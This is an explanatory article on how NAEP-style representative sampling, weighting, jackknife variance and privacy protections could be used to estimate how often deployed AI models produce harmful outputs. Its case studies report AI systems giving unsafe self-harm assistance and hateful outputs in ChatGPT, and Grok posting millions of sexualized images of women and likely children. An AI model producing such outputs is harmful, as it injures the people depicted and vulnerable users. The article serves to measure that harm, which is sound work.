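# Estimating how often deployed AI models produce harmful outputs: representative sampling, NAEP-style group reporting and user privacy

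## How NAEP measures a population without scoring individual students

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a recurring federal survey of what US students know in reading, mathematics and other subjects. Congress requires it, and the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, runs it and publishes the results as the Nation's Report Card. The results cover the country, the states, some large city school districts, and groups of students such as girls, Hispanic students or English learners. NCES neither reports nor keeps scores for individual students, because its statistical method estimates group results from students' answers without computing individual scores.

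Companies that offer AI models to the public have a measurement problem similar to NAEP's. A deployment is one product or application through which a model serves users, such as a chat app, a coding agent or a company's support bot. It produces far more replies than people could read, some of them harmful, in conversations that users expect to stay private. The harm rate, also called prevalence, is the share of a stated population of model outputs, conversations or users that meets a fixed definition of harmful. An evaluator might be able to estimate harm rates the way NCES estimates achievement, for all users and for groups of them, without exposing anyone's conversations. Whether this is possible depends on how NAEP gets from a list of schools to a published number, and on which steps protect students.

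### From school lists to a sample of students

A sampling frame is the list from which a sample is drawn, and the results cannot represent anything missing from it. NCES takes public schools from its own yearly directory, the Common Core of Data, and private schools from a survey that the Census Bureau carries out every two years, according to NCES's *Select Participants*. NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026 Part A Supporting Statement* (2025), a filing that seeks federal clearance for the survey, estimates the population at about 12 million students in grades 4, 8 and 12, in roughly 154,000 schools.

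The school lists are at least two years old by the time the samplers build a frame from them, so they can miss new schools (Lieber, 2025, *2026 Sampling Memo*). The samplers therefore pick at least ten school districts in each state that has that many, ask them which schools are new, and draw extra schools from the answers. NCES's *NAEP 2024 Sample Design* defines the target population by school enrollment, so the results don't cover children who learn at home.

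NCES draws a probability sample from the frame, which means every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If one kind of school is twice as likely to be selected as another, NCES can correct for the imbalance when it calculates the results. This correction isn't possible with a sample of volunteers, because their chances of selection are unknown.

Before drawing the sample, the samplers divide the schools into strata, which they sample separately. For the 2026 reading and mathematics tests, they handled each state on its own and split off any large city district that was to receive its own results. Within each part, they grouped schools by type of location, merging small categories until each held at least a tenth of the students (more in the city districts). They then subdivided these groups by the enrollment of the second and third most common racial or ethnic groups in that type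 of location. Last, they sorted the schools in each group by results on the state's own tests, alternating between ascending and descending order from one group to the next so that similar schools were side by side on the list. A computer then picked a random starting point and took schools at intervals down the list. Spreading the draw evenly along a sorted list prevents the sample from missing nearly all the low-scoring rural schools in a state, which could happen by chance in a simple lottery.

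The chance of selection is proportional to a school's size, up to adjustments for small schools. A school with 500 fourth-graders has five times the chance of a school with 100. Inside each chosen school the samplers then take about 50 students at random from a roster of names. The two steps cancel out. Let c be a constant that fixes the overall size of the sample:

- a student in the large school has a chance of c × 500 × (50/500) = 50c;
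- a student in the small school has a chance of c × 100 × (50/100) = 50c.

Every student has the same chance of being selected, and no school has to provide many more students than another. The rule for 2026 was to test everyone in a grade of up to 52 students and to draw 50 from a larger grade.

The cancellation fails where a school is so small that every student in the grade takes the test. NCES's *Computation of Measures of Size for the 2017 State Assessment* describes the fix. Schools that test everyone and have more than 20 students in the grade all get the same chance of selection, which again gives their students equal chances. Schools with ten or fewer get half that chance because a visit costs more per student there, so their students count double in the results.

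Sampling 50 students from one school is convenient, but the fiftieth adds less information than a first student from another school would, because students in the same school share teachers, a neighborhood and often a level of family income. A group of units that enter the sample together, such as a school's students, is called a cluster. The design effect measures the loss of information as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. NCES has found that a design effect of about two is reasonable for NAEP. At that value, the 1,750 students NAEP aims to test per subject and grade in a typical state estimate the state average about as precisely as a simple random sample of 875 students from across the state.

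In years without state results, NAEP adds a level of clustering above schools. NCES's *NAEP Assessment Sample Design* describes how samplers first choose about 50 to 100 of roughly 1,000 geographic areas, each made up of one or more counties, and then choose schools within them. Statisticians call these areas primary sampling units.

### Weights, and the schools that decline

If a group makes up one percent of the population, a sample that gives everyone an equal chance of selection will contain too few of its members to draw conclusions about them, so NAEP oversamples such groups. In the 2026 national tests of civics and US history, according to Lieber's memo, a public school was four times as likely to be selected as an otherwise similar school if it had at least five American Indian or Alaska Native students and they made up at least 5 percent of enrollment. A school was twice as likely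 to be selected if it had at least ten Black or Hispanic students and the two groups together made up at least 15 percent of enrollment.

Sampling weights remove the distortion. A unit's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection, so a student with one chance in 30 of entering the sample represents 30 students. The estimated average is the sum of each score times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. The same formula gives a harm rate if harmful outputs score 1 and all others score 0.

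Illinois shows how much the weights can matter. NAEP publishes separate results for Chicago, so it needs a large sample there. The 2026 targets in Lieber put 3,075 of the state's 6,460 sampled fourth-graders in Chicago. That is 48 percent of the sample, though the district has 17 percent of the state's public-school fourth-graders. Based on enrollment divided by sample size, each sampled child represents about 7 children in Chicago and about 32 elsewhere in Illinois. If Chicago averaged 220 points and the rest of the state 240 (invented figures), the raw sample average would be 230.5, while the weighted average, which reflects Chicago's actual share of the state's students, would be 236.5.

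The inverse chance is only the base weight. In NCES's *NAEP 2022 Weighting Procedures* (2026) several further factors multiply it:

- Schools and students who took part gain weight to stand in for similar ones who did not. This reduces bias and makes the weights more uneven, which raises the variance. NCES presumes that the trade is a good one.
- Extremely large weights shrink, since a few students with huge weights can swing a result.
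- In the state samples, a step called raking adjusts the weights until the reading and mathematics samples agree on key student characteristics.

Statistical adjustment can do little when most of a group doesn't take part. If the private schools that refuse have weaker students than the ones that agree, giving more weight to the schools that agreed leaves the estimate too high and makes it look better supported than it is. NAEP therefore sets minimum participation rates. NCES publishes results for a state or city district only if at least 85 percent of the originally selected schools take part. For national results on public or private schools, the minimum is 70 percent, and between 70 and 85 percent NCES must also analyze whether the missing schools differ from those that took part, according to NCES's *About the NAEP Mathematics Assessment*. In 2024, only 45 percent of the selected private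 schools took part at grade 4 and 34 percent at grade 8, so NCES reported no separate private-school results in mathematics for either grade. Participation in the states ranged from 97 to 100 percent.

### Giving each student part of the test

NAEP tests cover a lot of material and need several hundred questions. NCES's *Statistical Significance and Sample Size* estimates that one student would take five to six hours to answer them all. NCES therefore uses matrix sampling, in which each student takes only part of the test but the students together cover all of it. It divides the questions into blocks of 25 to 30 minutes and gives each student two.

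Which two is a matter of design. Take a small test with five blocks, A to E, of twelve questions each. Ten booklets cover every possible pair:

AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC, CE, EB, BD, DA.

Each block appears in four booklets, twice in first place and twice in second, so tiredness late in the session does not hurt some blocks more than others. If 50 students take the test and the booklets go out in rotation, five students get each booklet. Every student answers 24 of the 60 questions, every question gets 20 answers, and five students answer each pair of blocks. Analysts can use these pairs to see how performance on one block relates to performance on another. If each student received only one block, analysts could not tell from the data whether two blocks measure the same skill.

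This design is called a balanced incomplete block design, and handing out the booklets in rotation is called "spiraling". NAEP's real designs have more blocks than the toy version. They are also looser, and NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)* (2017) explains that not every block is paired with every other block. An evaluator could divide a bank of test prompts among AI products on the same principle.

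NCES adopted matrix sampling to save students' time. A useful by-product is that each student's record contains only two blocks of answers, which are a poor basis for judging a child.

### From answers to group results

Two blocks are also a poor basis for group results if the analyst scores every student and then summarizes the scores. Errors in individual scores cancel in a simple average, but not in the share of students above a standard, which is one of the main results NAEP reports.

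Suppose, for example, that students' true ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so 16 percent of students are above a cut-off set one standard deviation above the average. Suppose also that the short test's error in measuring each student has a standard deviation of 1.

- Raw scores contain both the ability and the error, so they spread too widely, and 24 percent of students appear to pass.
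- The best single guess for each student pulls the noisy score halfway back toward the average. These guesses are better for each individual, but as a set they bunch together, and only 8 percent appear to pass.

The right answer for the group is 16 percent, and neither set of individual scores gives it.

NAEP fits a two-part model that estimates the distribution of ability in the population and its groups directly from students' answers, without scoring individuals. The first part, item response theory, gives the chance of a correct answer as a function of the student's ability and features of the question, such as its difficulty. The second part relates ability to background characteristics. Together, they give a probability distribution of ability for each student in the sample, written p(θ | x, y), which describes how likely each level of ability θ is, given the student's answers x and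 group memberships y.

A computer draws twenty random values for each student from that distribution. These are called plausible values, and NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values* describes how analysts use them in place of the unknown abilities. In the made-up case, one draw per student fully restores the spread that the best guesses had lost. Across students, the draws have a standard deviation of 1, and 16 percent of them lie above the cut-off. The analyst computes the group result once with each of the twenty sets of draws, then averages the twenty results. Averaging each student's twenty values first would be a mistake because it would recreate the bunched-up best guesses.

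A plausible value is useless as a student's mark because it is partly random and depends on the groups to which the student belongs. Two students with identical answers can have different distributions because one has better-educated parents. This is sound practice for estimating a group average but would be indefensible on a report card. NAEP's *Plausible Values Versus Individual Scores* explains that in ordinary testing the individual scores come first and the population figures are derived from them, while in NAEP the population figures come first.

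The method gives trustworthy results for groups included in the statistical model, but results for other groups can be biased. NCES reduces this problem by including many group variables, though someone has to think of them before the analysis. Estimating a harm rate requires less statistical modeling because it involves counting judged outputs rather than inferring a hidden ability.

### Standard errors

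Every NAEP figure comes with a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically move if NCES repeated the assessment with another sample. Its square, the variance, adds up uncertainty from several sources, including the sampling of students and measurement. Measurement is uncertain because each student answered only some of the questions and might have answered differently on another day. The variation among the twenty sets of plausible values captures this part. Comparisons between the older paper tests and the newer digital ones also include uncertainty from linking the two scales.

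Textbook formulas for sampling error assume that the survey drew people one at a time. NAEP's sample doesn't fit that assumption because it uses strata, clusters and adjusted weights, so NCES estimates the variability with a technique called the jackknife. In the method described in NCES's *Replicate Variance Estimation for the 2017 Assessment*, the analyst first pairs similar first-stage units of the sample, such as schools. For each pair in turn, the analyst lowers the weight of one member, chosen at random, raises the weight of the other, and recomputes the result. If the result hardly changes, it does not depend much on which schools happened to be in the sample.

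The simplest version drops one school in a pair and doubles the weight of the other. Suppose four schools have equal weight, with averages of 230 and 250 in the first pair and 236 and 244 in the second. The overall average is 240. Dropping the 230 and doubling the 250 gives 245, a shift of 5. Dropping the 236 and doubling the 244 gives 242, a shift of 2. The variance is 5² + 2² = 29, and the standard error is its square root, about 5.4 points. In 2017 NAEP did this with 62 sets of replicate weights for each student, according to NCES's *Computation of Replicate Weights for Variance Estimation for the 2017 Assessment*. It also repeats the weighting adjustments for every set, so the standard error includes the uncertainty they add.

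An AI company could use the jackknife almost unchanged, because one user's conversations form a cluster much as one school's students do. Recomputing the harm rate with some users left out entirely and others counted twice would show how much the rate depends on a few users.

### Why a group needs 62 students

NAEP publishes a result for a group only if the sample contains at least 62 of its members. NCES's *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results* explains that the sample should be large enough to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the group's average and that of the whole population.

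The number follows in a few lines. Measure scores in standard deviations, and assume that the error in the population average is negligible because so many students contribute to it. With n students drawn at random, the group average has a standard error of 1/√n. Assume the usual two-sided 5 percent test, the level that NCES applies to its published comparisons. The observed difference then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as real. The observed difference scatters around the true one, so for 80 percent of samples to clear the bar, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Hence

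0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) / √n, which gives n = (2.80 / 0.5)² ≈ 31.

This holds for a simple random sample. With a design effect of 2 the variance doubles, the survey needs twice as many students to make up for it, and 2 × 31 = 62. (Without rounding along the way the answer is 62.8.)

NCES's second condition is that the students in the group come from at least five primary sampling units. Sixty-two students from two neighboring counties would satisfy the first condition, but the jackknife would have too few sampling units to compare, so the standard error would be unreliable.

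Both conditions protect readers from noisy statistics. NCES did not derive either from privacy, and neither would work as a privacy rule. If all 62 sampled students in a group gave the same answer to a question about their home life, a published figure of 100 percent would reveal each student's answer to anyone who knew that the student had taken part. The justification for the minimum of 62 concerns average test scores, half-standard-deviation differences and schools, so an AI company that adopted it because NAEP does would have no assurance that it protects confidentiality or gives reliable estimates of how often a rare event occurs.

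When a group has too few students in the sample to report results, NAEP samples more of its members. In 2005, only seven states had enough American Indian and Alaska Native students in the sample for state-level results in the National Indian Education Study, which runs alongside NAEP. By 2011, twelve states did, and in six of them NCES had oversampled schools to get enough students.

### What the law protects

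NAEP's confidentiality rests on statute. Section 9622 of the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education* requires random sampling that yields nationally and regionally representative data. It also requires results by race, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, gender, disability and limited English proficiency whenever feasible, which means that NCES has to collect those facts about each student. Against this stand several protections:

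- All personally identifiable information about students and their families must stay confidential, and so must information about individual schools.
- NCES, the board that sets NAEP policy and their contractors may not maintain a system of records that contains students' names, birth information, Social Security numbers or other identifying details.
- Federal officials may not use the data to rank or evaluate individual students or teachers, or to reward or punish students, teachers, schools or districts.
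- Participation is voluntary for students, schools and districts. Parents must hear of the test beforehand and may withdraw their child for any reason, and a student may skip any question.

NAEP still needs students' names for a while, because it draws its sample from school rosters. According to the 2026 filing, each selected school submits a roster of the whole grade, with names, month and year of birth, race, sex, and codes for disability, English learning and economic disadvantage. An exception in federal education privacy law lets schools share this information without parents' consent. The roster goes to the contractor that draws the sample. A different contractor stores the answers, and no single system ever has access to both a student's name and that student's answers. The contractors destroy the identifying information by April of the following year. Staff who willfully disclose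 identifiable information face up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

NCES also alters ("perturbs") some of the student-level data before anyone outside the agency sees it, so that any match between a record and a real child is uncertain. Only a review board and a minimal number of contractor staff know the details of the changes. Researchers who want the more detailed files need a license.

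These legal assurances can change. In spring 2025, NCES withdrew its pledge for NAEP under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, citing staffing changes at the Department of Education (Federal Register, 2025). NCES's *NAEP 2027 Clearance* still lacked the pledge in March 2026, but the assurances under the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002 remained in force.

### Three senses of exposure

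A survey can expose a person in three ways: someone may hold a record about them, a person or machine may read that record, or someone may learn something about them from the published results alone. NAEP protects against some of these more than others.

| NAEP protection | Sense of exposure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a sample | Held: most students have no test record | Schools submit rosters of the whole grade |
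| Two blocks per student | Held: each record covers a slice of the test | Scorers still read the answers |
| Separating names from answers, then destroying the names | Held and read: a scorer does not learn whose answer it is | The answers and group labels remain on file |
| No results for students or schools | Learned from publication | A group result can still reveal something about its members |
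| Perturbing the data | Learned from publication, or from researchers' files | Outsiders cannot check how strong the protection is |
| Minimum of 62 students | None by design | Groups whose members all answer alike |
| Ban on evaluating students | None: it limits what officials may do with the data | Everything in the three senses |

Most students' privacy is protected because they are never sampled. For the 2026 state assessments, NAEP aimed to sample about 267,000 of the 3.6 million public-school fourth-graders, or roughly 7 percent, so it has no answers on file for the other 93 percent.

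NAEP protects privacy least in the second sense, keeping answers from being read. It does not try to do this, and could not, because the answers have to be scored. In 2026 software was to score most of the operational reading questions, and people were to score the rest, along with the mathematics questions that need human judgment. Students are protected because the scorer does not know who wrote an answer, and an answer about fractions rarely reveals who its author is.

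That protection works poorly for AI conversations. People tell chatbots their names, employers, illnesses and relatives' troubles, so removing the account name from a conversation does not make it anonymous. Sampling also does less to limit the records held on AI users than on schoolchildren. NCES creates test records only for the students it tests, while a company that stores its users' conversations has all of them before a survey begins. Sampling those conversations reduces how many a grader reads, but the company still holds them all.

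## Which deployments, users and conversations the sample must represent

NAEP's designers choose the questions that students answer, but in a survey of a model's harmful outputs, the questions would come from the model's users. A model that helps children with algebra rarely receives a message about suicide, while the same model in a companionship app may receive many. Its harm rate could differ between the two products even if it gave the same reply to any given message in both.

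A harm rate therefore describes a model in a particular use, and it can change even when the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked weekly misbehavior rates in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat app, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For the median category of misbehavior, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed with the switch to the next model. OpenAI also altered the model's standing instructions during those periods, so shifts in what users asked may explain only part of the variation. Anyone publishing a rate needs to state which products, kinds of users and dates it covers, or readers cannot tell what a rise or fall means.

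### From deployments to turns

A sampler could select in up to four stages: deployments, users within them, conversations, and turns. A turn is one model reply together with the user message it answers. Multiplying the chances of selection at each stage gives a turn's overall chance, as it does for students within schools in NAEP. If the sampler takes 1 in 10 deployments, 1 in 1,000 users within each, 1 in 5 of each user's conversations and 1 in 8 turns from each conversation, a selected turn had a 1 in 400,000 chance of selection and represents 400,000 turns.

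Deployments differ in size far more than schools do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent 18 billion messages a week. A sensible design would always include the few largest products and randomly sample only the smaller ones.

Within a single product, researchers can draw turns directly from the log instead of sampling in stages. Williams and colleagues did this, giving every eligible user message the same chance of selection, so someone who sent 100 messages was about 100 times as likely to appear as someone who sent one. This method is right for estimating the share of turns that are harmful, but not the share of users who receive a harmful output.

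Chatterji and colleagues instead drew about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A turn in a 50-turn conversation is then one-tenth as likely to be sampled as a turn in a five-turn conversation. Suppose 900 conversations have five turns each and contain nothing harmful, while 100 conversations have 50 turns each and 1 percent of those turns are harmful. Then 50 of the 9,500 turns are harmful, or 0.53 percent, but sampling one turn from each conversation would give an expected rate of 0.1 percent. Weighting each sampled turn by the length of its conversation brings the expected rate back to 0.53 percent.

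The correction matters because some harms build up over long conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found a pattern in which it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, over 50 to more than 100 exchanges in a single conversation.

### What the denominator counts

Suppose 1,000 users have 10,000 turns in a week, and 20 of the model's outputs are harmful. All 20 reach the same four users. The harm rate is 0.2 percent of turns but 0.4 percent of users. If the 20 outputs had reached 20 different people, the rate per turn would still be 0.2 percent, while the rate per user would be 2 percent. The two rates are linked by

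share of turns = share of users affected × harmful turns per affected user ÷ turns per user,

which in the first case is 0.4% × 5 ÷ 10 = 0.2%. Publishing both rates shows whether harm is spread thinly or concentrated on a few people. The rate per conversation is a third figure. If the users had 2,000 conversations and the harmful outputs fell in five of them, it would be 0.25 percent.

The rate per user also depends on the length of the survey period. If different people receive harmful outputs each week, the share of users affected over a year will be much higher than the share affected in any one week, even if the rate per turn stays constant. So a figure for weekly users can't be compared with one for monthly users.

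Estimating rates per user intrudes more on privacy, because a grader (the person or, usually, language model that applies the harm definition) has to read all of a user's turns to establish that the user received no harmful output. If one of a user's 100 turns is harmful, a random sample of six will include it only 6 percent of the time. Chatterji and colleagues took up to six messages per user in one of their samples, which suits a study of what people ask about but would miss most users with a single harmful output.

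The evaluator also has to link each user's conversations. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing single transcripts. They found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. That rate can't be converted into a share of users, because a few people might account for many of those conversations or each might involve a different person.

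Even when conversations are linked, one person can be counted as several users. Chatterji and colleagues expect their user count to be somewhat higher than the number of people, because one person can have several logins, and someone using ChatGPT without logging in looks like a new user after clearing the browser's cookies. If a person with two accounts is harmed through only one of them, counting the accounts as two users understates the rate of harm per user.

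Turns have a different problem because the amount of work the model does in each one varies. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions, such as editing files and running commands, before it returns to the user. In a rate that pools chat and coding products, all of that work would count as one turn, the same as a one-line greeting. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of deployment avoids this.

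### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI has published one set of figures with both denominators. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of three mental-health concerns:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
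| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is seven times the share of messages for psychosis and mania, and five times for emotional attachment. Both measures are accurate, but they give very different impressions. For emotional attachment, the share of messages is three in 10,000, while the share of users is 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million accounts a week at the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

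The formula above can be used to estimate how concentrated the signs are. Chatterji and colleagues' totals for July 2025 work out at about 26 messages per user per week. Using that average, the formula gives about four messages with signs of psychosis or mania for each user who showed them, and about five with signs of heightened attachment. These estimates are rough because OpenAI rounded the shares heavily. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for users. The three rows also can't be added together, because some users and messages show more than one kind of sign.

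These figures describe the state of users, whereas a harm rate measures how often the model responds harmfully. A message from a suicidal user may receive a careful reply that directs the user to a crisis line. To get a harm rate, OpenAI would have to multiply the share of messages that show such signs by the share of those messages that the model answered badly. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI reported the second share only as a relative improvement, with undesired replies becoming 65 to 80 percent less frequent. It also reported scores such as 91 percent compliance on conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it chose those conversations for their difficulty and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic.

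In data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5 Thinking gave unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide in 5.6 of every 100,000 turns between August and November 2025. The October estimate of suicidal signs is equivalent to 50 per 100,000 messages, about nine times the rate of unsafe assistance. The two figures cover different parts of ChatGPT's traffic, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but anyone who treated the October estimate as a harm rate would probably overstate the harm several times over.

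### Where a sample could come from

AI has no directory of deployments comparable to NAEP's school lists. Each company knows its own products, but other businesses also build products on its models, such as support bots. They usually connect through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model's developer may see the requests without knowing who the end users are or what the finished product looks like. Some traffic can't be sampled because nobody retains it. Developers receive no record of conversations with open-weight models that people download and run on their own computers.

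An AI survey therefore can't yet produce a national figure like NAEP's. It can produce one for a named set of products, and the quality of that figure depends on which of three frames the survey uses.

Provider logs are the closest thing to a school roster, because a company can give every stored turn a known chance of selection. But few organizations have such logs. Data on real-world AI use sits with "a handful of labs", as Anthropic (2026) put it when announcing a pilot that let outside researchers study how people use Claude.

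**Volunteered or donated chats** are open to outsiders, but each chat's chance of selection is unknown, and people who know that strangers will read their conversations may withhold the most sensitive ones. Anthropic found that public collections such as WildChat lean toward casual use. Volunteering can also distort a company's own data. Sharma and colleagues tracked problems in Claude conversations over time, using those on which users had chosen to submit feedback. The rate of moderate or severe problems rose, but they could not rule out that the mix of people giving feedback had changed.

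Some models post their replies publicly. An outsider can draw a random sample of these replies without access to private conversations, and several groups did so in January 2026.

### Estimating sexualized images from Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photo and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. The number of images Grok posted rose from about 312,000 in nine days to more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

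The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X from December 29 to January 8 (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). An AI tool flagged 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. That scales up to about 3 million of all the images Grok produced in the period. A second process, in which researchers checked ages by eye, found 101 sexualized images of likely children, which scales up to about 23,000.

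With 20,000 images drawn at random, chance alone would move the 65 percent by less than a percentage point in either direction. Yet other estimates from the same public stream are much lower:

- Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 percent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. That total applies the share to nine days of posts, so it assumes that the images they did not analyze were similar.
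- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 images, of which 53 percent showed people in minimal attire. Women made up 81 percent of those cases.

Differing definitions account for much of the spread between the estimates. Multiplying AI Forensics' two figures gives about 43 percent for women in minimal attire, close to the 41 percent in the New York Times. The 65 percent figure also includes men and children. The estimates also cover different periods, so the 43 and 41 percent figures could be close partly by chance.

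All three estimates are shares of images, and none gives the share of Grok users who asked for such images or the number of people depicted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many of the people pictured had consented. Its definition counts a swimwear picture that an adult made of herself the same as one a stranger made of her.

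The public stream also covers only part of Grok's output. Grok's app and website generate images in private, and the restrictions X placed on the public account in January did not apply there. A survey of the public stream would have shown a steep fall in sexualized images even if every user had moved to the app.

Researchers can also lose access to a public stream. Conger and colleagues relied on an analytics company that collects posts from X. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualized images on the platform. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending when the Grok estimates appeared.

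### What the published studies left out

Studies based on provider logs also have gaps. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the exclusions in its pilot, which drew about 250,000 conversations for each of three research groups. The table lists these alongside the other studies' exclusions.

| Study | What it sampled | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
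| Chatterji and colleagues (main message sample) | Consumer ChatGPT plans, from May 2024 to mid-2025 | Business, enterprise and education plans; users who opted out of model training; users who gave an age under 18; logged-out users; deleted conversations; banned or deactivated accounts |
| Williams and colleagues (ChatGPT analyses) | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series Thinking models, August 2025 to March 2026 | Users who had not allowed use of their data for model improvement; Temporary Chats; OpenAI employees; ChatGPT Enterprise; API traffic; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; conversations with file attachments |
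| Sharma and colleagues (main sample) | Consumer Claude.ai conversations | Business and API use |
| Anthropic (pilot) | Claude.ai and Claude Code, its coding agent, April to May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers; for Claude Code, also consumers who had not opted in to data use |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Images that Grok posted on X | Images made privately in Grok's app or on its website |

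Many of these exclusions respect a user's choice or a business contract, and others are technical. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attachments because their software couldn't process them. Traffic excluded for any of these reasons is unlikely to resemble the rest. Companies ban some accounts for misuse, so removing banned accounts probably removes some of the people who tried hardest to get harmful outputs. That matters little in a study of everyday use like Chatterji and colleagues', but it would bias a harm rate downward. Leaving out minors means that the rate doesn't cover a group whose safety worries many people. Leaving out business traffic may bias the rate upward for some harms, since Sharma and colleagues found the problems they studied concentrated in personal areas such as relationships and health.

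Usage can also move outside the sampling frame. The share of ChatGPT messages asking for technical help fell from 12 percent to about 5 percent in the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have moved to the API and to coding agents, which their sample doesn't cover. If programming requests rarely lead to harmful outputs, such a move would raise ChatGPT's measured harm rate without its replies getting any worse.

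A company can count turns without reading them, so an AI survey could set a minimum for coverage, much as NAEP does for participation. Chatterji and colleagues had exact daily message totals for all consumer plans but classified the content of only a sample with many exclusions. Dividing eligible turns by total turns would show readers what share of the product's use the harm rate represents.

### How far off a partial frame can be

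Once the covered share is known, simple arithmetic limits the error. Take the rate of hateful content that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 39 per 100,000 turns, and suppose that the frame misses 30 percent of the product's traffic (an invented figure). If u is the unknown rate in the missing part, the rate for all traffic is

0.7 × 39 + 0.3 × u.

If the missing traffic contains no hateful outputs, the total is 27 per 100,000. If its rate is five times the covered rate, u is 195 and the total is 86. The true figure could be anywhere between these two totals, and a larger sample of the covered traffic would not narrow the range. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations for this model. If each supplied one graded turn, sampling error would move the covered rate by only about 5 per 100,000 in either direction.

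Better coverage narrows the range. If the frame missed 5 percent of traffic instead of 30, the total would be between 37 and 47 under the same assumptions.

The factor of five is an assumption, and it is the weak point of the estimate. Without a limit on the rate in the missing traffic, every uncovered turn could be harmful, and the upper limit would be about 30,000 per 100,000. A modest sample of the missing traffic, taken with the permission of the users or businesses involved, would replace the assumption with a measurement. Suppose that 100,000 randomly chosen turns from the uncovered 30 percent contained 60 hateful outputs. The total would then be about 45 per 100,000, with a sampling error of about 6 in either direction. That precision requires a random sample of the missing traffic. If only the customers with the least to hide agreed to take part, the rate for everyone else would still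 be unknown.

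## How large a sample a rare harm requires

Even when the sampling frame covers all of a product's traffic, an estimated harm rate depends partly on which turns the sampler happens to draw. For a simple random sample of n turns, k of them harmful, the estimate and its standard error are

p̂ = k / n and SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ).

For a rare harm, 1 − p̂ is close to 1, so the standard error as a fraction of the estimate is about 1/√k. Relative precision therefore depends on k, the number of harmful outputs in the sample. A sample with 100 harmful outputs has a relative standard error of about 10 percent, whether it contains 10,000 turns or 10 million.

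The rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT differ by as much as thirtyfold among the kinds of content that OpenAI disallows, so the required sample sizes do too. The last column of the table gives the number of turns needed for a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 20 percent of the rate. The sample must include about 96 cases of the disallowed content, since 1.96/√96 = 0.2.

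| Category | Rate per 100,000 turns | Expected cases in 250,000 turns | Relative standard error | Turns needed for ±20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 276 | 6% | 87,000 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 98 | 10% | 246,000 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 9 | 33% | 2.6 million |

With only nine cases, an exact 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 6.8 per 100,000. The company would know that unsafe self-harm assistance is rare, but not whether the true rate is half the measured rate or nearly double it.

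The same arithmetic can help distinguish real changes between models from noise. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the measured rate of hateful outputs rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000, while the self-harm rate fell from 5.0 to 3.7. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations for the older model and 700,000 for the newer. If they graded one turn per conversation, the increase of 21.2 in the hateful-output rate is more than five times its standard error of 3.8. The 1.3 fall in the self-harm rate is smaller than its standard error of 1.7 and could easily be due to chance.

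### When the sample contains no harmful output

If the true rate is p, the chance that n random turns contain no harmful output is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So an evaluator who finds no harmful output in n turns can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the rule to a sample of 100,000 conversations, where a harm with a true rate of about 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

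Finding no cases in 250,000 turns puts the upper limit on the rate at 1.2 per 100,000. ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, a rate just under the limit would still produce more than 200,000 harmful outputs a week.

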